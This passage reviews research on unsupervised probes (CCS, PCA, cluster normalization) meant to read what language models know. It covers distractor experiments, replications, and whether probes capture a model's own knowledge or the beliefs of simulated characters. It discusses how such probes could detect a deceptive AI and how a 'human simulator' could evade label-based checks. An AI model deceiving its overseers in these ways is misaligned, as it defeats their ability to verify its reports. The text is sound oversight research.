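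In the majority example, the finer category would have to combine the true answer with the majority's answer. But A, B and C behave the same way whether the majority's "yes" is right or wrong. The method can separate categories only if the views behave differently across them, so it can't recover the truth here.

Steinhardt and Liang tested their method on images built to satisfy their original assumption, that data come in three independent views. They made each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each picture. The error estimates were accurate even after they dimmed parts of the images to make them unlike the training data. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that real data often satisfy the assumption, which they call the most restrictive part of their framework.

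### Why two views can be enough in co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used two views, as CCS does, to find the home pages of university courses. One view was the text on a web page, and the other was the text of links pointing to it. They trained a classifier on each view with 12 labelled pages. The classifiers then labelled the unlabelled pages they were most confident about, and both trained on the results. After 30 rounds, the combined classifiers had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. Labelling every page "not a course" would have given an error rate of 22%.

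Blum and Mitchell assume that either view, the page's text or the text of links to it, is enough to classify a page, and that the views are independent given the correct label. Under these assumptions, they prove that unlabelled data can make a weak initial classifier as accurate as desired, provided the classification rule is learnable from noisy labels. Suppose any course page's text can occur with any link text that points to a course page, and the same is true of other pages. Then if the two views' classifiers always agree, they must give all course pages the same label, and likewise all other pages. This leaves four possible labellings: the correct one, its reverse, "course" for everything and "not a course" for everything. The weak initial classifier identifies the correct one.

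In CCS, the two views are the "yes" text and the "no" text for a question. Each "yes" text occurs with exactly one "no" text, because both contain the same question. Giving opposite labels to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" therefore does not constrain the labels for a pair about whales. This is why the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues hold for any set of answers. Blum and Mitchell warn that their method may learn nothing if the two views are always identical.

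Errors on the two halves of a contrast pair are also unlikely to be independent, because the same network processes both and the texts differ by only a word. If the network has learned a myth, both activations will probably reflect it.

The experiments on LLaMA 30b show that the errors can be far from independent. At layer 56, the average CCS loss was 0.003. The two halves can be treated as two classifiers, where the "no" half answers "yes" if its output is below 0.5. Each pair on which they disagree has a loss of at least 0.125, so they disagreed on at most 2.4% of the pairs. If their errors were independent and both did better than chance, each would be wrong on at most 2.4% of the questions, but the probe was wrong on 43%.

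Using a different network for each half would help only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. Networks trained on similar internet text may well reproduce many of the same misconceptions.

Co-training's independence assumption is also questionable. Blum and Mitchell call it somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people usually write a page and the links to it, but they add that their own theorem can be seen as showing why the assumption is not so plausible.

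### Constraints in place of labels

Agreement constrains a classifier's outputs, and a more specific constraint can work better. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained a network to track a pillow thrown across a room. Instead of giving it labels for the pillow's height, they penalized it when its outputs over five successive frames did not fit a parabola with the curvature that gravity produces. On new images, its outputs had a 90.1% correlation with the measured heights, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels.

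The constraint worked because little else in the video follows a parabola with a known curvature. Stewart and Ermon acknowledge that they rely on other solutions not existing or being too strange for training to find. Burns and colleagues made a similar assumption about negation, but many more features satisfy their rule than follow such a parabola.

To track a person walking at a steady speed, Stewart and Ermon used a weaker constraint, which required the outputs to change at a constant rate. A network that gives the same output for every frame satisfies this constraint, and training always produced such a network until they added a reward for varied outputs and a penalty for outputs outside a fixed range. The confidence term in CCS is also meant to rule out a trivial solution.

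Stewart and Ermon's third experiment used a rule of logic. Two networks had to learn to detect Mario and Peach in video-game images where Mario always appears when Peach does. Answering "yes" to everything satisfies this rule, so Stewart and Ermon again rewarded varied outputs. That still allowed a wrong solution, in which the Mario network answers "no" when Mario is alone and "yes" when neither character is present. They ruled this out by restricting each network to one small region of the image when computing its answer, rather than by adding more logic.

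Rewarding confidence is also an older idea. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a few labelled examples while penalizing uncertain predictions on unlabelled ones. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a prediction of 50% and 0.47 bits for one of 90%. The penalty pushes the boundary between the classes into regions with few examples, which helps if the classes form well-separated clusters. They stress that unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels unless the researcher assumes a connection between the two, such as each cluster belonging to one class.

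Grandvalet and Bengio tested what happens when the assumption is false by generating two clusters of points with the correct boundary running through the middle of both. A standard method that models the clusters became less accurate as they added unlabelled points. Their own method did about as well as training on the labelled points alone, because they had used labels to choose how strongly to reward confident outputs, and the best weight was close to zero. CCS also rewards confident outputs, but it has no labels that could show when to stop.

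### Separating factors without supervision

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that an unsupervised method cannot separate the properties that vary in data without assumptions about both the method and the data. The paper studies images, where these properties, called factors, might be an object's shape, size and position. A method that tried to avoid choosing a target in advance by first separating all the properties and then looking for truth among them would therefore need such assumptions.

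For example, let z₁ and z₂ be two independent factors, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new factors, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes the original two. For any program that generates images from the original factors, another program can generate exactly the same distribution of images from the new ones, so no method that uses only images can determine which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any independent factors with a probability density.

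Real data may still have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. The team also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Researchers who use CCS have a similar problem when they choose between probes by their loss.

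The theorem allows factors to combine in any way, including nonlinearly, so it doesn't apply directly to linear probes. An older result shows that independent factors can be recovered from a linear mixture if the factors aren't normally distributed. If a network's activations were such a mixture, this method could separate the features, but someone would still have to identify which one was truth. The result doesn't cover truth and majority opinion, however, because they aren't independent. In the example with A, B and C, they coincide on 80% of the questions.

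## Probes that find the most prominent feature instead of truth

The theorems about the CCS loss don't show whether training produces probes that follow irrelevant features. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding such features to the text. They knew which texts had which feature, so they could measure how well a probe predicted the correct answers and how well it predicted the added feature.

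They used Chinchilla, along with the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 and FLAN-T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from IMDB film reviews, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and DBpedia, where the task is to identify the topic of a short text. In each experiment, they ran CCS, the PCA method and k-means with 50 random seeds per method, using a single prompt template. They reported all 50 CCS probes, not only the one with the lowest loss, to show how much the results vary.

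### Banana and Shed

The standard prompt shows a film review and ends by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added a full stop and a word to the end of this prompt, using "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word.

With the standard prompt, all three unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment well on Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The PCA method and k-means instead separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. The CCS probes fell into two groups, and many separated the two words perfectly. Because the words were assigned at random, a probe that separates them perfectly gets the sentiment right only half the time.

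Choosing the CCS probe with the lowest loss would probably not have helped. A network can distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" with certainty, but the sentiment of some reviews is ambiguous, so a probe that tracks the added words should have a lower loss than one that tracks sentiment.

The effect depended on the model and the dataset. Chinchilla showed a similar pattern on BoolQ, although accuracy was already low without the added words. On DBpedia, the difference between correct and incorrect answers remained the most prominent feature, so the PCA method and k-means still did well. Some CCS probes learned the correct answers there, while others learned the added words. The added words affected FLAN-T5 less, but some of its CCS probes also learned them.

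On T5, every unsupervised method scored near chance on DBpedia, although a supervised probe solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the answers were in the activations but were not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find. This inference is weak because they measured the supervised probe's accuracy on its own training data, which it may have memorized.

Another weakness of the comparison is that adding a word changes which token supplies the activation, because the text now ends in "Banana" or "Shed" instead of the answer word. Adding the same word to every review would have separated this effect from the effect of having two different words. The change of token might explain some of the lost accuracy on sentiment, but it can't explain why probes sorted the reviews by the added word.

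### How a shared word survives the subtraction

Because "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair, subtracting one activation from the other should cancel it. In an online discussion that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues started about their paper, one reader objected that a probe for "Banana" would also have a high consistency loss.

A co-author replied that CCS had instead learned the XOR of the added word and the answer word. This probe gives a high output to "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed", and a low output to "negative. Banana" and "positive. Shed". The two halves of a pair always get opposite outputs, and which half gets the high output shows which word was added.

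We can add this to the toy model of normalization. As before, u is the direction for the answer word, a is the strength of its effect, v is the direction for truth, and t is 1 or −1 depending on the correct answer. Let w be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The network represents the added word along a direction y, and its combination with the answer word along another direction z with strength c:

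"positive" half: a·u + t·v + w·y + c·w·z

"negative" half: −a·u − t·v + w·y − c·w·z

If the added words and the correct answers are both balanced, w and t average zero. Normalization then removes only the answer word's effect, a·u. Subtracting the halves cancels the added word's own effect, w·y, and leaves:

2t·v + 2c·w·z

The variance is 4 along the truth direction and 4c² along z. The PCA method therefore finds truth if c is less than 1 and the added word if c is greater than 1.

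The size of c also matters for CCS, because the confidence loss pulls the probe towards high-variance directions. Schouten and Bloem found that Llama 2 probes trained on film reviews with only that loss had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the activations' direction of greatest variance.

The explanation requires the network to represent a combination that seems useless, but the co-author suggested why it might do so. If a network represents A, B and their XOR along separate directions, a later layer can compute any yes-or-no function of A and B as a weighted sum. For example, if A and B are each 1 or −1, their product AB is the XOR with its sign reversed, and (A + B + AB − 1)/2 computes "A and B", since it equals 1 when both are 1 and −1 otherwise.

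Sam Marks doubted this and tried to refute it with experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The texts were statements about cities, some containing "not", with either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a linear probe could detect the XOR of the name and the presence of "not" almost perfectly. Marks then normalized the statements with and without "not" separately, as CCS does with the two halves of its pairs. After that, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR.

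As a control, Marks shuffled the network's weights, and a probe then got no more than 75% accuracy on the XOR, which is possible even if the network doesn't represent the XOR at all. The original result therefore depends on what the network learned in training, not just on its activations having thousands of dimensions. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, another participant found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training.

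A combination of features can be detectable without being prominent. In Marks's data, the name and the word "not" were visible among the three directions with the most variance, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction onwards. But pairing and normalization remove the effects of the individual words, so the main features left for the probe to find in the "Banana" experiment were the XOR and truth.

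The position of the added word may also have strengthened the combination, through the kind of interference that commenters proposed to explain Marks's results. The activations came from the end of the added word, so the network may have represented the earlier "positive" or "negative" differently at "Banana" than at "Shed".

Stronger normalization is not an obvious solution, because truth in a contrast pair is also an XOR. A procedure that removed all such XORs would remove truth too.

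### An opinion stated in the text

Real datasets rarely end in "Banana" or "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next used a person's opinion. They wrote a prompt describing Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, with whom everyone agrees and whose answers everyone copies. After the review, they added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. They then added the question "What do you think?" and ended the text with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

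CCS, the PCA method and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately on Chinchilla, but predicted the review's sentiment poorly. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the paired differences along the three directions with the most variance, the points split into two main groups by Alice's opinion. Each group split further by the review's actual sentiment, so the activations still contained the correct answer, but less prominently.

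The other two datasets usually gave the same result, and so did the other layers of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues tested. They also varied how many times the prompt stated Alice's view, from zero to seven. One mention was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5. FLAN-T5 needed more, and the main experiments on it used five. They suspect that instruction tuning made FLAN-T5 somewhat more robust.

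Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have found what Alice believes, because a simpler explanation fits the results equally well. Each text contains the word "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once at the end, and the probe may only detect whether the two words match. If Alice says "positive", the words match in one text of the pair and differ in the other, so a probe that detects a match predicts her opinion perfectly without representing anything about her.

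Rewording the opinion, for example as "Alice would happily watch it again", would help separate the explanations. The prompt also makes the model likely to predict a final answer that agrees with Alice, so the probe might detect whether the text continues as predicted. The experiment clearly shows that the methods can miss the correct answer when another contrast is larger, but it is much weaker evidence that they detect a character's beliefs.

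### An opinion left unstated

The next experiment removed the explicit statement of Alice's opinion. Each prompt began with three examples in which Alice chose a text's topic from two options. Then came a new text and a contrast pair with her possible answers. In the standard version, she answered all three examples correctly. In the modified version, she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the answer "Company". For example, she said a text about the drinks company Thai Beverage was about an album.

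About half the new texts described companies, and the rest covered 13 other topics. A probe that predicted Alice's answers would be right on the other topics and wrong on companies, so its overall accuracy would be about 50% whichever way its sign was set. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the sign using only the texts on other topics. Then accuracy near zero on companies means that the probe follows Alice's bias, while accuracy near 50% means that it does no better than chance on them.

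On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice's bias on texts about companies, while all of them did relatively well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. The PCA method and k-means were mostly accurate on company texts too. But the plotted activations formed four clusters, separated both by which option was correct and by whether the text was about a company, so the researchers think these methods could instead have separated the texts by topic.

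The results on the other two models were different. FLAN-T5 probes were accurate with both versions of the prompt. On T5, CCS was much more accurate on texts about companies than on other topics, where it was about 60% accurate, even when Alice answered every example correctly. Farquhar and colleagues think these probes had mainly learned whether a text was about a company. The researchers hadn't added this distraction to the wording, but they had made it easier to learn by choosing companies for half the texts.

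Alice had not yet answered the final question, so the probe can't have been comparing two stated answers here. But the earlier examples establish a pattern, and a network trained to predict text needs to represent which answer continues it. A direction for the answer the text leads us to expect would produce the same results as a direction for Alice's opinion.

### Three wordings of one question

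The last of these experiments added no distracting feature. Farquhar and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, attached a correct or incorrect answer to each, and formed contrast pairs by ending the text in "True" or "False". They compared three wordings:

- The default wording gave the question and the answer, then asked whether the answer was true.
- The literal wording first gave instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
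- The professor wording gave the same instructions but presented them as instructions to a Professor Smith.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes, especially the PCA method and k-means, were less accurate with the default wording than with the other two. The literal wording raised accuracy without mentioning a professor, so the improvement did not depend on adding a character. The differences were less consistent on FLAN-T5, and most results on T5 were close to chance.

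Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to interpret questions literally should not affect a method that detects knowledge. One could reply that the instruction matters because a model may compute whether an answer is literally true only when the text calls for it. The default wording would then leave less information for any probe to find.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports a later experiment that tested the same three wordings with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another dataset with many misleading statements. A supervised probe reached 81% with every wording. The PCA method rose from 66% with the default wording to 79% with each of the others. CCS rose from 66% to 73% with the literal wording and 76% with the professor wording.

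In Mistral, a linear probe could find the correct answers about equally well with all three wordings, and the instructions mainly made those answers easier to find without labels. The instructions did not make the model's own answers more accurate. They were correct 72% of the time with the default wording, 71% with the literal wording and 65% with the professor wording. A researcher without labels could not have used the model's answers to identify the best wording for the probes.

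The same team repeated the test on TruthfulQA itself, but accuracy varied too much between probes to support a conclusion. They also read through the dataset and judged many of its questions ambiguous.

### Are planted distractors a fair test?

Farquhar and colleagues concede that adding "Banana" and "Shed" is heavy-handed and that nobody would do this when checking a model for deception, so one could object that they created the problem they found. They reply that real data may contain patterns that nobody has noticed, such as some questions beginning with "What" and others with "Why". A plain default prompt isn't necessarily safe either, since the default wording did worst on TruthfulQA.

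Schouten and Bloem's COPA result is a better answer to the objection, because nobody had planted the contrast they found between pleasant and unpleasant events. Distractors can therefore occur naturally, at least when the answers are whole sentences with their own content.

Another attempt to find a natural distractor failed. Farquhar and colleagues wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and tested whether CCS would find the beliefs of people who hold that stance. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and probes that did not generalize to the questions used to interpret them. They became less confident in their hypothesis, but most still gave it a probability of 90% to 95%, and one gave it 75%. The result is weak evidence in either direction,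 but it shows that choosing statements with a political slant is not enough to find a character's beliefs.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) trained supervised and unsupervised probes on every layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. It says the two kinds of probe differ because an unsupervised probe needs the desired feature to be the most salient difference within the pairs, while a supervised probe only needs the feature to be present. In 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues, existing methods did significantly worse when faced with several difficulties, including salient features other than truth.

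Experiments that deliberately plant a feature are a fair test of what the methods look for, but they can't measure how often the methods fail on real questions. That depends on how often real questions contain a contrast larger than the one between correct and incorrect answers.

### Normalizing within clusters

If the distractor splits the questions into groups, one remedy is to find those groups and normalize each one separately. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues call this cluster normalization in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. The procedure needs no labels:

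1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself. The researchers required at least five pairs in each cluster.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the "positive" halves and the "negative" halves separately, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Train CCS or apply the PCA method to the results from all clusters together.

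The toy model shows why this can work. Averaging the two halves of a pair cancels everything except w·y, the effect of the added word, so the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, w is always 1, so the combination adds the same c·z to every "positive" half, and subtracting the cluster's average removes it. The same happens in the "Shed" cluster. The truth signal remains because each cluster still contains both positive and negative reviews.

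Laurito and colleagues repeated the distraction experiments on six models from 2023 and 2024 with two to nine billion parameters, and again trained 50 probes for each setting. They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest. They normalized the test data in the ordinary way, since a useful probe should also work on texts outside the training clusters. The table shows the average accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

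| Method | Random words (%) | Alice's stated opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, ordinary normalization | 53 | 56 |
| CCS, cluster normalization | 77 | 77 |
| PCA, ordinary normalization | 51 | 68 |
| PCA, cluster normalization | 81 | 69 |
| Supervised ceiling | 94 | 85 |

When the prompts included random words, cluster normalization closed about 60% of the gap to the supervised ceiling for CCS and about 70% for the PCA method. When they included Alice's opinion, it improved CCS by 21 points but the PCA method by only one. It also tended to help on the other models, though it made the probes less accurate on Phi-2 when the prompt included Alice's opinion.

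With ordinary normalization, most CCS probes on Mistral were close to chance on the actual sentiment, but only a few followed Alice's opinion, so their low accuracy doesn't mean that they had learned it. Probes on other models followed her opinion more often, though less often than Farquhar and colleagues had found. A planted feature can therefore prevent a probe from finding the correct answer even if the probe doesn't learn that feature.

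The experiment with Alice's unstated bias did not replicate. On Mistral, most CCS probes gave the correct answer about companies even with ordinary normalization, and none came close to the 0% accuracy that would indicate Alice's bias. The PCA method was 100% accurate on companies and on other topics. Laurito and colleagues failed to reproduce the original effect on three models and think size is the most likely reason, since Chinchilla is about ten times as large as Mistral. This fits the original results on T5 and FLAN-T5, which are also much smaller than Chinchilla and did not show the effect. But Chinchilla is the only large model in the comparison, so the effect of its size is hard to separate from that of its other properties.

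This failed replication also shows that unsupervised probing can find latent knowledge. With the biased examples, the accuracy of Mistral's own answers about companies fell from 96% to 39%, because the model tended to continue Alice's pattern. The PCA method still recovered every correct answer from Mistral's activations. But the correct option happened to be the most salient contrast in this model, and the researchers could confirm this only with labels.

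Cluster normalization also relies on an assumption about salience, namely that the pair averages separate the questions by the distractor but not by the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues say that the averages should contain no information about the correct answer and that this seems to hold in practice, but that it may need further investigation.

The assumption could fail for film reviews. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so its sentiment remains when we average their activations. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, "positive" would be correct for every pair in one cluster and "negative" for every pair in the other. Normalizing within the clusters would then remove truth along with the answer word. If the clusters only partly separated the sentiments, normalization would weaken truth rather than remove it, as happens in ordinary normalization when the answers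 are unbalanced. This may partly explain why the repaired probes remained below the supervised ceiling, though Laurito and colleagues did not test it.

Cluster normalization made almost no difference to the effect of wording. On CommonClaim, the PCA method was equally accurate with ordinary and cluster normalization for all three wordings, and the accuracy of CCS changed by at most one point. Every question in a set has the same instructions, so clustering can't separate the questions by wording. Laurito and colleagues conclude that cluster normalization can remove distracting features but can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

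## Telling the model's own knowledge from beliefs it simulates

A planted word such as "Banana" has nothing to do with truth, so a few labelled questions would expose a probe that follows it. A probe that follows the beliefs of a person, a group or a typical human judge is much harder to rule out, because most of those beliefs are correct. They also obey the rule about negation, stay the same when someone rewords the question, and extend to new questions. The probe therefore passes every consistency check that works without labels and most tests that use them.

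Simulating an author's beliefs helps a network predict text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) explains that each document on the internet is coherent, even though the internet as a whole is not. To continue a text arguing that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to predict what else such an author would believe. The experiments with Alice's opinions were meant to find probes that follow simulated beliefs, but simpler explanations fit most of the results.

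### Burns's case for a short list

Burns saw this problem and argued in December 2022 that researchers could probably solve it. His argument concerns a future model that knows things no person knows, and it rests on four premises:

1. The model represents whether a text is true, even when people can't tell. Burns imagines a prompt that contains very hard questions with correct answers. A good predictor would expect the next answer to be correct as well, so it would benefit from representing which answer that is.
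2. The model consistently represents only a few other truth-like features. What people in general would think is often useful for prediction. What Bill Gates would think rarely is, unless the text asks about him.
3. Researchers can list these features. They could train one CCS probe, then look for another with a low loss whose answers are uncorrelated with those of the first, and so on.
4. Choosing from the list takes little information. Burns expected to need one to three bits, which is enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought that ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

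Burns gave the first premise a probability of 75% to 80%, including cases where researchers would have to prompt or train the model somewhat differently. He also guessed that the truth-like features in the models of the time corresponded roughly to what a human would say is true. If so, researchers can't use those models to test whether CCS would find a model's own knowledge rather than human opinion, because the models don't represent the two separately.

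The search in the third premise could easily miss the truth. Suppose human opinion is right on 90% of a balanced set of questions, so its correlation with truth is 0.8. If the search has already found human opinion and then accepts only answers uncorrelated with it, it will exclude truth. The search could instead require perpendicular directions, which would allow correlated answers, but it could then keep returning nearly the same answers, as happened with Roger's 20 perpendicular probes.

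Burns hoped to make the final choice between features without labels. On questions beyond human ability, a feature that tracks human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while one that tracks the model's own belief should give a confident answer. This would work if the simulated person knew the limits of their knowledge. But people are often confident and wrong, and some, such as committed astrologers, hold firm views on questions that nobody can settle. The confidence term in CCS also pushes every probe away from 50%, including one that tracks an uncertain person's opinion.

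He sketched a different test for a feature that represents what a deceptive AI would claim. Such an AI would lie exactly where its claims differ from the model's own beliefs. If it must keep track of its lies, the features used to simulate it should predict these disagreements better than the features behind the honest answers do. This test would not detect a simulated agent that is sincerely mistaken, because that agent has no lies to keep track of.

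### How many agents a model might represent

An early critic of CCS doubted the second premise because GPT models are so good at role-play. The critic expected a model to have hundreds of truth-like features, one for each of many political and philosophical outlooks. These features would conflict in complicated, overlapping ways, and a majority vote among them could be wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument about superintelligent agents, which they expect to simulate other agents, some of them also superintelligent, and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. A misaligned agent might have a good model of an aligned one. An agent might even simulate a near-copy of itself that is wrong about one claim, because working out what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason. Some of the features that represent this knowledge might appear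 only with particular prompts, so a search with one prompt could miss them.

Like Burns's arguments, these are about what would be useful for a network to represent, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solid evidence for theirs. They also question premises one and three together, because the accuracy of CCS does not show that the model's own knowledge is among the features CCS finds. A simulated person's beliefs could also agree with human raters on most of a dataset.

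### What labels can exclude

The number of labeled questions needed to rule out rivals grows slowly with the number of rivals. Suppose a rival agrees with truth on 90% of questions. On random questions with correct labels, it matches the first n labels with probability 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 44 questions. With 1,023 such rivals, 110 questions would bring the expected number of survivors below 0.01, and with a million rivals, 175 would be enough. Ruling out a single rival that agrees with truth on 99% of questions to the same standard would take 459. Real probes make errors, so a researcher would have to count mismatches instead of rejecting a candidate after the first one. That takes more questions, but the number still grows slowly as rivals are added.

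This calculation assumes that the rival gets some correctly labelled test questions wrong. The human simulator, the reporter that gives the answer a human judge would believe, gets none of them wrong if the same judge supplies the labels, so no number of correct labels can rule it out. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that labelling errors even favour it. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a feature that tracks truth perfectly has only a 64% chance of matching all 44, while the human simulator is certain to match them.

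Labels can therefore rule out most of the critic's hundreds of outlooks, because people can check many of the claims those outlooks get wrong. But labels can't rule out an outlook that is wrong only about claims nobody can check, such as the near-copy that gets a single such claim wrong.

### Beliefs of characters in stories

Several experiments have looked for separate representations of what different agents believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories in which a character may miss an event. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk," and trained supervised probes to predict whether the statement is true in the story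 and whether the character believes it.

They ran these probes on the 2023 model Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, and read the activations of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads across the layers could detect whether the statement was true. On Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Noor's belief is another XOR, of whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. If the four cases are equally common, a probe that reads the two separately can be at most 75% accurate, so the result for the middle layers is above that limit.

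To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues added a vector to the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about the characters' beliefs. The table shows the share of correct answers when the character saw the event, when the character missed it, and in both versions of the same story.

| Model and added direction | Saw the event (%) | Missed it (%) | Both versions (%) |
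|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, "character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, "character believes it, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, "character believes it, but it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction for the character's belief alone had no useful effect. The direction that contrasted the character's belief with reality nearly doubled the share of stories in which Mistral answered both versions correctly. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose in one version and fell in the other, so the direction seems mainly to have pushed answers towards false beliefs. DeepSeek's scores of 63% and 74% mean that it must have answered both versions correctly in at least 37% of stories, and the observed figure was 38%. The Mistral result is therefore fair evidence that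 the representation affects behaviour, while the DeepSeek result is much weaker evidence.

A 2024 follow-up covered several model families and sizes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it found that belief representations became more reliable with size and instruction tuning. Irrelevant changes to the prompt altered the representations of other people's beliefs, but the representation of the true state of the story was fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that, in a simple grid world, many attention heads in a model that processes video also encode a character's beliefs linearly.

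Steering that improves a model's answers about beliefs doesn't necessarily act on a representation of belief. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used steering to raise the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on questions about characters' beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Using probes, they linked the gain to more activity related to perceiving emotions and less activity related to questioning. An intervention that changes so much at once could improve the answers in many ways.

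*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation more closely, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of one story into the same place in a second story. In one example, the correct answer was "tea" for the first story and "coffee" for the second. Copying the activation at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the model's answer for the second story to "beer", the other drink in that story. Since "beer" was the correct answer to neither question, the activation must have carried the position of the answer in the story. Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea", so by then it carried the drink itself.

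When a story states that one character can see another, the network uses a further marker to look up what the second character did and adds it to the first character's beliefs. This suggests that the model stores who did what and works out a character's belief when a question calls for it, instead of working out every character's beliefs in advance. That gives Burns's second premise some support, because a probe would not find the beliefs of people whom the text gives no reason to consider. But Prakash and colleagues used very simple stories and analysed only those for which the model answered correctly. The beliefs of a character who has not seen the contents of a jug also differ from the truth in a much simpler way than those of someone with a different worldview.

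### Beliefs of characters about the real world

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scored the statements with supervised truth probes, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

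The researchers compared several ways of creating a character. Prompting the model and fine-tuning it on 300 answers in the character's voice both made it play the part convincingly but barely changed the probe's scores. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, also trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions. For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They also had the model assert each false claim, then challenged it and measured how often it stood by the claim.

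| Training | Rise in truth score | Claims defended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the misaligned model's figures concern different claims. Its rise in truth score was measured on statements such as denials of historical atrocities. Within each kind of training, though, the behaviour and the probe provide separate evidence. A model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin usually withdrew his mistakes when challenged, often without leaving the role. This fits the idea that the model represents the character's errors as errors.

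Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction separating statements a character would believe from those the character would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This result is weaker than it sounds because the statements on both sides were false, so truth could not have contributed to the difference between them. A direction for everything Darwin believed, including the many things he had right, would probably overlap substantially with the truth direction, and an unsupervised probe might find that broader belief direction.

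Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers. A simple probe's classifications reversed when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the probe had to track the facts regardless of which answer the model was supposed to give.

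They then replayed conversations in which the model seemed to claim consciousness or to teach the spiritual power of chakras. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it rated non-factual answers as more factual on questions about the conversation's topic. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Probes trained with CCS usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and sometimes failed on general questions too.

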